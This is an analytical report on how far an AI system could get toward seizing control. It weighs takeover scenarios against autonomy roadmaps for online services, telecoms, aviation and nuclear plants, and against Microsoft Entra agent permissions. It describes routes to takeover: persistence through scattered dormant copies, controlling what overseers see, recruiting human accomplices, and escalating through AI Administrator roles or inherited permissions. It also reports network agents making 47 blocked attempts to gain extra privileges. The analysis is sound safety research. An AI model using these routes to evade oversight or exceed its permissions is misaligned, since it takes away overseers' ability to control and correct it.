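The team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. They expected an AI to fail unless it had extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and could keep going without humans to support it.

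Of these, only control of physical systems is clearly a form of operational authority, and it is narrower than what many scenarios assume. An AI following the greenhouse-gas route would need to control a large amount of chemical manufacturing, but not banks, hospitals or office laptops. Doing harm short of extinction would require much less. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the study found an AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

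Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that RAND's study concentrates on the wrong step, because once humans have lost control, an AI could order some people to kill others with fairly simple weapons and take as long as it liked. This criticism is fair if the question is takeover, since an AI that already ruled would have many options that RAND's three cases leave out. But it assumes that the AI can stay in control, which requires some of the powers in dispute.

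### Which powers could an AI do without?

The answer differs for each outcome. The entries below are rough judgements that assume an AI at least as capable as a skilled human team.

| Power | Serious damage | Lasting loss of control | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide administration | Not needed if many machines share a flaw | Not needed if the AI can get computers of its own | Needed over some fleets that people depend on |
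| Persistence | Not needed | Needed, unless removal would cost too much | Needed |
| Power over oversight | Not needed for a fast attack | Helpful early on, but speed or secrecy may replace it | Needed, unless overseers can no longer act |
| Reach across sectors | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, directly or through people |
| Running infrastructure without human maintainers | Not needed | Not needed while people keep the machines running | Not needed while people keep working for the AI |

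Without fleet-wide administration, an AI has to break into machines one at a time, which is slower and gives defenders more chances to notice. An AI that only wants to survive may need only rented servers, as in the headquarters that Karnofsky imagines. In tests described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud accounts, but a human accomplice could pass those for them. Computing power alone would not amount to a seizure, though. An AI with only its own servers can do research, earn money and write to people, but it can't run a port or a power grid until it controls the machines there or the people who operate them.

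Persistence is the hardest power to replace. If an AI lacks it, one successful clean-up ends the attempt. An AI can persist by having copies in many places, even if people could easily delete each one, as in the scaled-LLM scenario. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, an AI that can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure is not far from being able to use that skill to acquire resources and persist. As of June 2026, no confirmed real-world incident had gone that far.

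Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. It could survive in one region with only some of these, and if people contained it, it might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. A government may also be unwilling to stop the worst incidents even if it can, because doing so might mean shutting off electricity that life-support equipment depends on.

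If an AI has no power over oversight, people can watch it and intervene while it is still weak. Speed can make up for some of that lack of power. *Signals in the Noise* contrasts human hacking campaigns, which take weeks or months, with an AI agent that could acquire resources within hours. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, uncertainty about the attacker had a similar effect. Neither advantage would last through years of rule. An AI that ruled that long would have to control what its overseers see, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, or make sure they can't act on what they see.

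An AI with authority in only one sector is vulnerable to people in the others. An electricity company, for example, could cut off its data centre. Human allies could provide the authority it lacks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI still dependent on human labour could secretly influence world leaders, pay individuals and companies to carry out tasks, or hack infrastructure. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems announce that they are the new government, and more than a few per cent of people, but less than half, accept them, including employees of a company that makes robots. A global war follows. Such allies would bring their own accounts, keys and expertise, so the AI's effective authority could grow while its formal authority stayed small. But they could change their minds,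 and recruiting that many people would be hard to keep secret.

### Could people maintain the machines?

An AI can't kill everyone and survive unless it can maintain its own chips, power stations and factories. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as the name for a milestone, reached when AIs have enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves if every human died. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did important physical jobs for them.

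In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about how many people that would take. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. They wouldn't need special skills, because the AI could watch through cameras on their heads and direct them through earpieces. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he expects it to take tens of millions of people, because the remaining jobs are small and scattered. For example, somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable.

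Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee argues, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AIs on this knowledge, and that more capable AIs could work much of it out by trial and error. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

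Their disagreement about how many workers an AI would need affects how much authority a seizure needs. A few thousand workers could live around one industrial site, and an AI might pay or threaten them. Tens of millions, spread over many countries, would have to keep turning up for work, and Lee doubts that people would tolerate this. The AI would need effective control over their employers or governments. So on Lee's view, an AI without robots needs more authority over human institutions, which makes it harder to drop the assumption that the AI has control across many sectors.

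### How far could a foothold take an AI?

Even if each power has substitutes, a sceptic can object that the scenarios overstate what any AI could hold, because the substitutes depend on other people and take time. Banks can freeze accounts, accomplices can talk to the police, and companies can repair a shared flaw once someone has exploited it. Lee's experience of reporting on robots also counts against quick physical takeovers. Six years before his debate with Cotra, Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere without a major hardware breakthrough, but they still haven't.

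The usual reply is that a highly capable system needs only a little authority at first, because it can gain the rest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns against assuming that confining an AI to the internet would severely restrict it. Human hackers have done a great deal over the internet, and the head of an organisation could now work entirely remotely.

The comparison with hackers is good evidence about where an attack could start, but the comparison with an executive is weaker. Employees and banks act on an executive's emails because they recognise the executive's position. An AI would have to obtain that position, impersonate someone who holds it, or persuade people to follow its instructions without it. It might manage this many times, but each attempt could expose it.

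Defenders can try to block enough of the purely technical routes to a takeover that an AI has to rely on methods such as persuasion, which carry a significant chance of failure or detection. Gruetzemacher builds on work at RAND by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who propose security measures based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. One example is hardware that prevents an autonomous machine from acting without cryptographic authorisation.

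The superintelligence in MIRI's account might get around these measures too, but the foothold argument is much weaker for systems closer to human ability. Those systems would need more time and help to get from an internet connection to control of a port or a power grid, and each permission people withhold adds a step at which someone might notice what they were doing.

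## What authority do roadmaps and official guidance project?

Plans for deploying AI in IT and infrastructure generally withhold the permissions that would make a takeover easier. Many of them use numbered scales of authority. Researchers have written one for online services, and industry bodies and regulators have written others for telecoms networks, aircraft and nuclear plants. The numbers aren't comparable between scales, and an AI at a high level can have less authority than the level's label suggests.

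### A ladder for online services

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, survey AI systems that help engineers keep online services running. They rank each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, so their ladder measures operational authority directly. In a simplified version of their notation, an agent at time t chooses its next step, which might be a query, a test, an action or a call for human help. If the step is an action aₜ, then

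aₜ ∈ Aₜ

where Aₜ is the set of actions the agent may take at that moment without asking anyone. Gathering more evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it can't add anything to Aₜ.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new version of some payment software that gradually fills up the computer's memory. Payments slow down, the checkout page keeps retrying them, and the extra traffic slows everything further until customers abandon their orders. Restarting the software helps for a while, but only going back to the previous version removes the fault. Applied to this incident, the five levels look roughly like this:

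- Level 0, offline analytic: the system ranks the components most likely to be at fault, using data that people supply.
- Level 1, copilot: it summarises the incident and recommends going back to the previous version. An engineer decides, and does the work.
- Level 2, read-only investigator: it chooses for itself which records to look at next, such as memory use and then recent releases, but it can't change anything.
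- Level 3, supervised operator: it prepares the change and makes it once an engineer has approved it.
- Level 4, bounded closed loop: it notices the slowdown, finds the cause and restores the previous version by itself, because engineers have approved this kind of action in advance.

At Level 4, the agent's actions must be reversible. It tries each change on a small part of the service first, then checks that the service has recovered. People write the policy, review exceptions and keep a kill switch. Even at this top level, the agent acts within limits set by someone else, and no level allows it to change those limits.

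Zhao and colleagues expect higher authority to consist of "many narrow envelopes" rather than one universal operator. They also say that if unsupported actions become more common, or the monitoring data the agent relies on changes, its team should return it to watching without acting until new tests justify more authority.

### What 22 published systems did

The same survey audits 22 systems built on language models, drawn from literature published up to August 2026. It scores only what each system did in its evaluation, not what its designers hoped it would do later.

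| Level | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 14 |
| Read-only investigator | 6 |
| Supervised operator | 0 |
| Bounded closed loop | 2 |

So only two of the 22 could change a running service without fresh approval. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to the engineers on call. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents.

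STRATUS, the other system with write authority, divides the work among several agents, and only its repair agent can make changes. Its designers aim to guarantee that a failed repair never leaves the service worse than before. The guarantee holds only if nobody else is changing the service at the same time, every change can be undone faithfully and the risk of each action is bounded. The first condition looks fragile, since several engineers may be trying fixes during a serious outage. So far the evidence for STRATUS comes from interactive benchmarks.

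There is no controlled evidence of how either system affects real services. Such evidence would compare services with and without the system and measure both recovery and side effects. The only evidence of that kind in the survey is for Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines. Its developers measured results over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues think this was possible because Narya chooses from a small set of actions under narrow safety conditions.

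No system works as a supervised operator, with an engineer approving each change. This is a little surprising, since developers might be expected to try that stage before letting an AI act alone. Nissist and STRATUS skip it because a short list of permitted actions partly replaces an approver.

The audit leaves out marketing claims and general coding agents, and companies don't write papers about everything they run. Some may let agents do much more inside their own data centres. The audit is therefore weaker evidence of how much authority companies have granted than of how little anyone has shown about the safety of higher authority.

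Weak diagnosis is one reason for caution. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark in the survey, accuracy was 76.0% for naming the correct service but only 20.7% for finding the complete set of causes, so an agent could restart the right service for the wrong reason. Models are improving quickly, and this weakness may not last. But on this ladder, a better model moves up a level only if its team also has better evidence that the model's actions are safe.

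### Higher rungs on other ladders

Zheng and colleagues, who described the two ExxonMobil systems, published a framework of five Allowed Autonomy Levels in July 2026. The levels are named for what the human does: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". They expect most applications to stay at the first three. At "eyes on", an agent carries out a multistep task under supervision, and either a human approves its actions or there is a way to reverse or mitigate them.

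At "mind on", people set goals and limits in advance but don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible. At "mind off", people set policies and the agent runs operations within them, without routine supervision or reversibility. Zheng and colleagues say both levels need much stronger justification. Their expectation comes from experience at one oil company, so it isn't a forecast for the whole economy.

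An agent at Level 4 for online services, which may take only reversible actions, would probably belong near "eyes on", the middle of the ExxonMobil ladder. To choose a level, a company first assesses what the system can do, which sets the highest level it can choose. It then lowers the level until the risk is acceptable, and must redesign the application if even the lowest level is too risky. The choice depends heavily on whether people can undo the agent's actions. Nobody can reliably reverse a command to a chemical plant the way a programmer can reverse a change to stored code.

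Two agents at the same autonomy level can also have different permissions. *AI-GRACE* uses levels only to summarise how independent an agent is, while the agent's operating envelope sets what it may do.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider an agent that could pursue any sub-goal without checks or permissions. They think people may never choose to allow this, because such an agent would have to make moral decisions and current agents are bad at them. They want stricter limits on irreversible tasks, including ordinary ones such as making a trade or sending an email outside the company.

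They also give a commercial reason for keeping authority narrow. In high-stakes work, monitoring an AI properly may make it more expensive than hiring a person. This reason applies even to companies that have never thought about takeover, but it would weaken if other AI systems could do the monitoring reliably and cheaply.

### Telecoms networks

The telecoms industry has the most detailed scale of autonomy, set out in the *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, an industry association whose members include network operators and their suppliers. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, depend on whether people or the system perform five activities: carrying out changes, noticing what is happening, analysing it, deciding what to do, and handling "intent", the goals the network has to meet. At Level 3, people still set the intent and share the analysis and decisions with the system. At Level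 4, the system performs the other four activities itself and shares intent with people. At Level 5, it handles all five in every scenario, across many services and even into the networks of partner companies.

Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* interprets Level 5 as the point where the system sets its own intents. TM Forum defines intent as a way of expressing users' requirements, goals and constraints, so this may not mean that an AI chooses its own goals. A Level 5 network might just turn a customer's request for a reliable connection into settings without an engineer.

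The blueprint's timetable is for Level 4. From 2025 to 2027, operators concentrate on 20 selected scenarios, such as managing faults in one part of a network. From 2028 to 2030 they add more scenarios, including complex ones that run from end to end. For fault management, the system repairs whatever it can repair remotely, although a person must review certain cases. If somebody has to visit the site, the system diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. TM Forum sets a target for the share of this work that is automatic:

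automation rate = sub-scenarios handled automatically ÷ all sub-scenarios ≥ 90%

Operators have made some progress. Boasman-Patel's *Introducing TM Forum's Autonomous Network Mission* reports that more than 70 telecoms companies and partners have committed to reaching Level 4 in key domains by 2025–2027. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that in November 2025 TM Forum presented 37 certificates for progress towards Level 4. Of the operators surveyed for Bain & Company's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks*, 20% said they had reached Level 4 or 5 in selected domains.

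Yet TM Forum puts the industry as a whole between levels 1.5 and 2.1, according to ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), which summarises a May trade report. The figures are compatible because operators earn a level for a particular scenario or domain, and most of their work is still at lower levels.

A narrow domain can affect many people. According to the same account, China Mobile has deployed autonomous fault management across regions with 660 million subscribers. But even Level 5 can cover just a small part of the industry. Bain mentions that Google Fiber reportedly aims to reach Level 5 by the end of 2025, but only for its backbone network.

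Many of these sources have something to sell. Huawei, Ericsson and ZTE, which helped write the blueprint, make network equipment. Bain sells advice to telecoms companies, and TM Forum is introducing a course on measuring autonomy levels. Their forecasts may therefore be too optimistic about how fast this will happen, but none of them would gain much by understating how much authority the AI will have.

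The NGMN Alliance, another telecoms industry group, wants operators to have security, governance and common standards in place before they claim Level 4. TeckNexus' *Level 4 Autonomous Networks Are Coming* argues that in real deployments, a network's autonomy level is an increasingly poor indicator of how well its operator governs it. If so, certifying a network's autonomy level does little to show that the operator controls it.

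### Aviation

European aviation has a much slower timetable, and its roadmap includes a level of AI that humans can't override. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, describes three main levels. At Level 1 the AI assists people, and at Level 2 it works with them as a team. Level 3 is advanced automation, where a human can override the system's decisions and actions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B.

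EASA's reason for Level 3B is that it could keep a flight safe after human oversight has failed. For example, a system might land an aircraft whose only pilot has lost consciousness, and it would have to ignore any controls the pilot's body was pressing. The system would have absolute authority over one aircraft for perhaps half an hour. The airline could still remove it the next day, and the regulator could still withdraw its approval.

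For large commercial aircraft and air traffic control, EASA expects the first approvals of Level 2 and Level 3A around 2035, automation without human oversight gradually by 2050, and full autonomy most probably later still. These dates are predictions based on what companies told EASA, and the agency says they aren't targets. Drone makers want to introduce automation sooner.

The predictions date from May 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since, but EASA is still working through the same stages. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The roadmap schedules the final version for 2028. Aviation regulators can hold back a capable system for years while they decide what evidence to require, so faster progress in AI may not bring the dates forward by much.

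At a conference for Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) described near-term uses of AI as "incremental rather than dramatic". It also warned that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. The person needs a workable job, with training, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from its mistakes.

The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, a European research partnership, leaves people the air traffic control situations that are too complex for automation. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AI system Agent-4 gets the work that is hardest for humans. SESAR's division of work makes sense as long as people are better at the difficult cases, but it gives no reason to keep them in charge if that changes.

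### Nuclear plants and electricity control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 lists levels of AI autonomy. At Level 1, AI gives people insight, and at Level 2 it collaborates with them. At Level 3 it makes decisions under human supervision, and at Level 4 it makes them with no human intervention. The Commission calls the levels notional and attaches no dates to them. They help it decide how closely to examine a proposal, so listing full autonomy doesn't mean the Commission has approved it or expects it soon.

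NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American electric grid, requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with people certified as system operators. Its personnel standard, PER-003, does not define levels of AI authority or set a date for removing human operators.

However, software already acts on its own on the grid. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and automatic controls adjust the output of power stations every few seconds. These systems have operational authority in the full sense, but each can do only a few fixed things. A language-model agent with the same formal permissions would be harder to assess, because it could combine those permissions in ways that engineers hadn't planned.

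### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

General forecasts of autonomous work come mostly from companies that advise technology buyers. Gartner, which sells research to IT departments and their suppliers, predicted in 2025 that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. In July 2025 it surveyed more than 700 chief information officers, who expected that in 2030 AI would do 25% of IT work alone and people using AI would do the other 75%.

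Both forecasts are more than a year old. The shares could be too low, given how much agents have improved since. They could also be too high, because Gartner expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. The survey records managers' expectations, which may influence what they buy, but managers have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

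Neither percentage is a good measure of authority. Approving a small refund and opening a company's firewall to the internet each count as one decision. If AI does a quarter of IT work on its own, it might reset nearly all the passwords and assign none of the administrator roles, or it might do some of every task.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Government cyber agencies recommend giving AI agents much less authority than the industry forecasts suggest. On 1 May 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

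The agencies want a human to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent takes it. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that an agent approved for low-risk work shouldn't be able to move on to riskier work by itself. They also say that until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should put reversibility ahead of efficiency and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

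But the agencies open the same guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". This doesn't strictly contradict the advice, since a power company can use an agent to sort maintenance requests without giving it access to the grid. Still, it is hard to see how an agent could support a mission-critical capability while doing only low-risk work, and the agencies evidently think that some organisations already use agents for riskier work than they would like. No organisation is required to follow the guidance.

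The agencies also recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy at each phase, and reducing both if something goes wrong. "Low-risk tasks only" is therefore probably a starting point. The guidance sets no dates or upper limit for the later phases, so it doesn't rule out large grants of authority in the 2030s.

### Share of tasks and control

Most of the industry targets and forecasts measure the share of work that AI does without approval. Boasman-Patel describes each higher level of telecoms automation as having more automated processes and less manual oversight. But in takeover scenarios, the outcome depends on who can administer the systems and who can stop the AI. An AI can do almost all of an organisation's work while people still administer the systems and can stop it.

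Suppose a telecoms company has 1,000 kinds of operational task. One agent does 950 of them alone, but it can't change its own permissions, edit the logs or touch anyone's account. A second agent only decides who gets administrator rights. Measured by share of tasks, the first agent scores 95% and the second 0.1%. Yet the second could make itself an administrator and take over the other 999 tasks, while the first would have to break into a system to gain any more authority.

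None of the five activities on the TM Forum ladder is about control in this sense. An operator could reach Level 5 in every scenario whether humans kept full control of the AI's permissions, monitoring and off switch or gave all of it to the AI. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's role in security and the committee's vote on whether to freeze it matter a great deal, but neither would change an automation rate.

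The share of tasks does matter indirectly. TM Forum's objectives for fault management include the number of employees moved to other work. If enough of them leave, the company can still switch the AI off, but it may no longer have anyone who can run the network by hand, and switching the AI off would then mean accepting a long outage. People lose control of Alex in a similar way in Cotra's story.

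The table shows scores for the highest levels of the main plans, for telecoms Level 4, which has dates attached, and for the Five Eyes advice. It also shows where a plan leaves a measure open.

| Plan | Reach | Depth | Duration | Revocability | Power over oversight | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online services, bounded closed loop | One service, or a few | Change, by approved actions | Until the team demotes the agent | High, with a kill switch | None | One sector |
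| ExxonMobil framework, "mind off" | Much of one organisation | Change, and possibly administer | Standing | Depends on the policies | Left open | One sector |
| Telecoms, Level 4 | Part of an operator's network | Change | Standing | Left open, though an operations team remains | Left open | One sector |
| Telecoms, Level 5 | An operator's network and parts of its partners' | Change, and possibly administer | Standing | Left open | Left open | One sector |
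| Aviation, Level 3B | Probably one aircraft or one block of airspace | Change | Probably one operation at a time | None during the operation, high afterwards | Left open, though nobody can overrule it in flight | One sector |
| Five Eyes advice | Only what the task requires | Change for low-risk tasks, propose for the rest | Until the job is complete | High | None | One sector |

Some of these plans would already give AI systems as much reach as they have in the early stages of a takeover story. A Level 4 telecoms system could affect far more people's daily lives than Agent-4 does inside OpenBrain in September 2027. Agent-4's authority is deeper, and it has more power over oversight, because of its security role. No plan in the table clearly gives an AI either administrator rights or power over oversight.

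The entries marked "left open" weaken the case that projected authority is limited. The plan for online services and the Five Eyes guidance explicitly keep control with people. The telecoms ladder mostly doesn't address whether people keep control, and that omission isn't evidence that operators will withhold administrator rights. Finding out requires checking the permissions of particular systems.

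The scores for spread may also understate how widely a single AI model would be used. Each plan gets a score of one sector partly because each industry writes its own plan. If a telecoms company, an airline and a bank all built their agents on the same model, each roadmap would still show an AI confined to one sector, and nobody would be responsible for counting how many sectors used that model.

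## How far can one agent's permissions reach?

Most roadmaps leave open whether operators will give agents administrator rights, so it helps to look at software that grants or refuses such rights. Many companies use Microsoft Entra ID, a directory, to record who can sign in and what they may do. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, now generally available, extends the directory to AI agents. Each organisation has its own copy of the directory, called a tenant. An agent has its own account in the tenant, and administrators assign roles and permissions to that account much as they would for an employee.

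### What Microsoft blocks

Microsoft says that many powers over users and roles were designed for "a human administrator with careful intent". An agent works quickly and at scale, and with those powers it might delete accounts or change security settings that nobody meant it to touch. Microsoft therefore doesn't let anyone make an agent a Global Administrator (who controls the whole directory), a Privileged Role Administrator (who decides who holds which role), or a User Administrator (who manages people's accounts).

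Microsoft also restricts what agents can do through Graph, the interface that programs use to read and change a company's Microsoft data. An agent that draws organisation charts can get permission to read every employee's profile, but not to edit them all. Microsoft also blocks permissions to manage every application or change every role assignment, and a company's own administrators can't make exceptions.

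These limits restrict agents less than Microsoft's description suggests. Microsoft says agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, such as a reader role, but its June 2026 list of permitted roles had 84 entries, 55 with "Administrator" in the name.

### Four roles an agent can hold

An Exchange Administrator runs the company's email. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Administrator* (2026), the role has global permissions in Exchange Online, including over mailbox backups. It can also change the members and owners of most Microsoft 365 groups, which companies use to share files and calendars, but not those that carry directory roles. Many alarms and approval requests arrive by email, so an agent in this role could have some power over oversight without access to any monitoring tool.

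A Windows Update Deployment Administrator chooses which updates to offer to which groups of devices, and when, according to Microsoft's *Windows Update Deployment Administrator* (2026). The administrator can set an update to install without any action by the person using the device. The update catalogue holds only content that Microsoft has added, according to the Windows administration blog petervanderwoude.nl, so an agent in this role couldn't distribute its own program. But it could withhold a security patch from a whole fleet of devices or install a faulty Microsoft update on all of them at once.

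The Microsoft Entra Joined Device Local Administrator role gives its holder local administrator rights on every Windows device joined directly to the directory, and Microsoft offers no way to limit it to some of those devices. A local administrator can install software, open other users' files and often turn off security tools. Someone who loses the role can keep these rights for up to four more hours on a device where they are signed in. However, Microsoft describes all this for people who sign in to a device, and an agent would still need a way to sign in to the devices or reach them over the network.

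AI Administrator is the role most likely to give one agent power over others. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* (2026), a March notice to customers, announced that holders of the role could create, change and delete agents and manage the credentials that agents use. They can also approve access requests from apps and agents for the whole organisation, except requests for application permissions in Microsoft Graph. In late June, *Ai Administrator* (2026) recorded a change to Microsoft's documentation that gave the role control over the full life cycle of agents and their templates, including restoring deleted ones.

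The security firm Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests of who can change agents and the templates behind them. Only 60 succeeded, but accounts with the AI Administrator role could do everything the firm tried on a template, including adding a new secret for signing in. Judging by these permissions, an agent with this role could probably control many of the other agents in its organisation, though the tests did not demonstrate this with a real agent.

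Oddly, the list of permitted roles leaves out Agent ID Administrator, which Microsoft designed for managing agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) revealed a flaw in that role. Blocking it achieves little if an agent can get most of the same powers through the AI Administrator role.

### Other routes and changing limits

Agents can get authority from individual permissions as well as from roles. Compass Security also tried to assign agents 1,041 permissions across 79 Microsoft services and other resources. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 are probably harmless, but the firm classed six of the permitted Graph permissions as dangerous. At least one of the six can be used to assign directory roles, so an administrator who can't make an agent a Global Administrator can still give it a permission that lets it appoint one.

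The firm found no restrictions on the roles that agents can hold in Azure. An agent can even be an Owner, which lets it decide who else has access. For a company that runs its business on Azure servers, this might matter more than anything in the directory.

The limits have also changed during 2026. In June, Microsoft didn't let agents hold custom roles, which organisations assemble from individual permissions. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of the documentation, shows that Microsoft later dropped this rule but kept blocking highly privileged directory roles. As of April, Microsoft didn't let organisations include actions for managing agents in custom roles. If that restriction still holds, a custom role can't give an agent power over other agents.

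A role can also gain powers while its name stays the same. Microsoft (2026) did not label the AI Administrator role as privileged in January, but did by late June. Accounts that already held the role gained new powers in a March update without being reassigned, and an organisation that objected had to remove the role from them. A supplier can therefore expand operational authority by editing a role's definition, even if nobody at the customer has decided to.

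### One approval for many agents

In Microsoft Entra, developers can create many copies of an agent from a template called a blueprint. Each blueprint can have up to 250 agents in one tenant, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). An administrator can approve permissions once for the blueprint instead of separately for each agent. Microsoft calls these inheritable permissions, and they apply to every agent from that blueprint, including those created after the approval.

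An agent inherits a permission only if the developer has marked it as inheritable and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint's account in the tenant. The agent may also hold permissions of its own, so that roughly

effective permissions = (granted to the blueprint ∩ marked as inheritable) ∪ granted directly

where ∩ means permissions on both lists and ∪ means permissions on either. In one of Microsoft's examples, Priya builds a help-desk agent that at first only answers questions. Later her company wants it to create incident reports as well. An administrator grants that permission once, and every copy of the agent can use it. In another, Lin builds an agent for sensitive administrative work and leaves its permissions off the inheritable list, so each installation requires a new decision.

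The developer can also make all of a particular service's permissions inheritable. Any of those permissions later granted to the blueprint then pass automatically to all its agents. Together, 250 agents can access only what one could, but they can act at the same time, and the other 249 can continue if one is disabled.

Inheritance also makes formal authority harder to audit. Microsoft warned that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent's own page, only in the temporary token the agent uses to prove what it may do. An auditor who checks only that page could badly underestimate the agent's authority. Auditing may be getting easier, since Semperis' *Exploring the Microsoft Graph data model* describes new fields, still in beta, that represent the inherited permissions.

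### Agents that run cloud systems

Entra can make much broader permissions available than a careful operator grants. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's network engineers restrict more than 20 of their own agents, which help run a network across hundreds of data centres. The agents have read-only access by default. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, software checks whether it may use that platform, tool, function and set of values, and whether the circumstances are right. For example, a rule might allow an action only during a live incident and on no more than ten devices. Each agent also acts on behalf of a particular person and can never do more than that person could.

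These agents can't change network devices or the core platform. If one finds a fault, it passes the repair to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes require approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

The agents still have some operational authority. Malik and colleagues count more than 1,400 tasks that agents resolved autonomously, and a system that picks the playbook affects what happens to the network, even if it can't write the steps. Over eight months the team recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their remit because they hallucinated abilities. These are the team's own figures, and the count of unauthorised changes leaves out any harmful changes that the rules allowed.

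One less cautious permission lets the agents write to some telemetry systems, which hold the measurements engineers use to monitor the network. The agents may only add notes, but if one could alter the measurements, it would have some power over oversight even without direct control of any router. The team does keep a separate, uneditable record of every agent action.

Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft offers to its cloud customers, can make changes itself once someone approves them. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer asks it to fix a faulty setting. The agent drafts a plan, waits for an administrator to review it, then carries it out using either its own account or a person's permissions. In that example it is a supervised operator, the level at which Zhao and colleagues found no published system. Its reach depends on what the customer lets those accounts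 do.

| Agent | Reach | Depth | Revocability | Power over oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Administrator | The company's email and most of its groups | Administer, for email | High | Some, through emailed alerts |
| Windows Update Deployment Administrator | Devices in the update service | Change, using Microsoft's updates | High, though installed updates remain | Slight |
| Joined Device Local Administrator | Every directly joined Windows device | Administer, on each device | High, with a delay of up to four hours | Serious on those devices |
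| AI Administrator | Agents across the tenant | Administer, for agents | High, unless it has prepared other agents to act for it | Potentially large over agents |
| Microsoft's network agents | Hundreds of data centres | Read, and change through playbooks | High | Possibly some, through telemetry |
| Azure SRE Agent, with approvals | Whatever the customer chooses | Propose, then change once approved | High | Depends on the customer |

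The AI Administrator role is the closest in the table to a takeover scenario, because an agent with this role could help decide what other agents may do. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has a comparable position at OpenBrain through its work on security. But a Global Administrator could remove an agent's AI Administrator role, and the role itself gives no authority in another company.

### Do limited grants add up?

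No single agent in the table could administer the computers of many organisations. But thousands of organisations may each grant similar permissions to copies of one model, and if the copies misbehaved together, their combined reach would be much larger than any administrator had intended to approve. For this to happen, four conditions have to hold:

- Many organisations use the same model, or models with the same fault.
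- Something makes the copies act at about the same time, such as a message between them, a date, an update or a shared reaction to events.
- The copies have write access. Agents that can only read might leak data everywhere, but they couldn't change the machines.
- People detect the problem too late to withdraw permissions from most of the copies.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the first and third conditions combine. Suppose that 10,000 organisations use agents built on one model, that 30% of them grant write access, and that 10% of those also grant a role covering every device. Then the number of organisations with an exposed fleet is

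10,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 300.

If each of the 300 organisations has 2,000 devices, the total is 600,000 devices. That total depends heavily on the share of organisations with write access that grant a device-wide role. If only 1% do, 30 organisations remain, with 60,000 devices. If every organisation followed Microsoft's network engineers, who don't let agents write directly to devices, the total would be close to zero.

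Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID's New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* (2026) covers a review by Silverfort, an identity-security firm, of its own customers. Just over half had agent identities in their tenants, and about half of those customers had 100 or more. Silverfort's customers aren't a random sample, and the figures don't measure how many of the agents can change anything.

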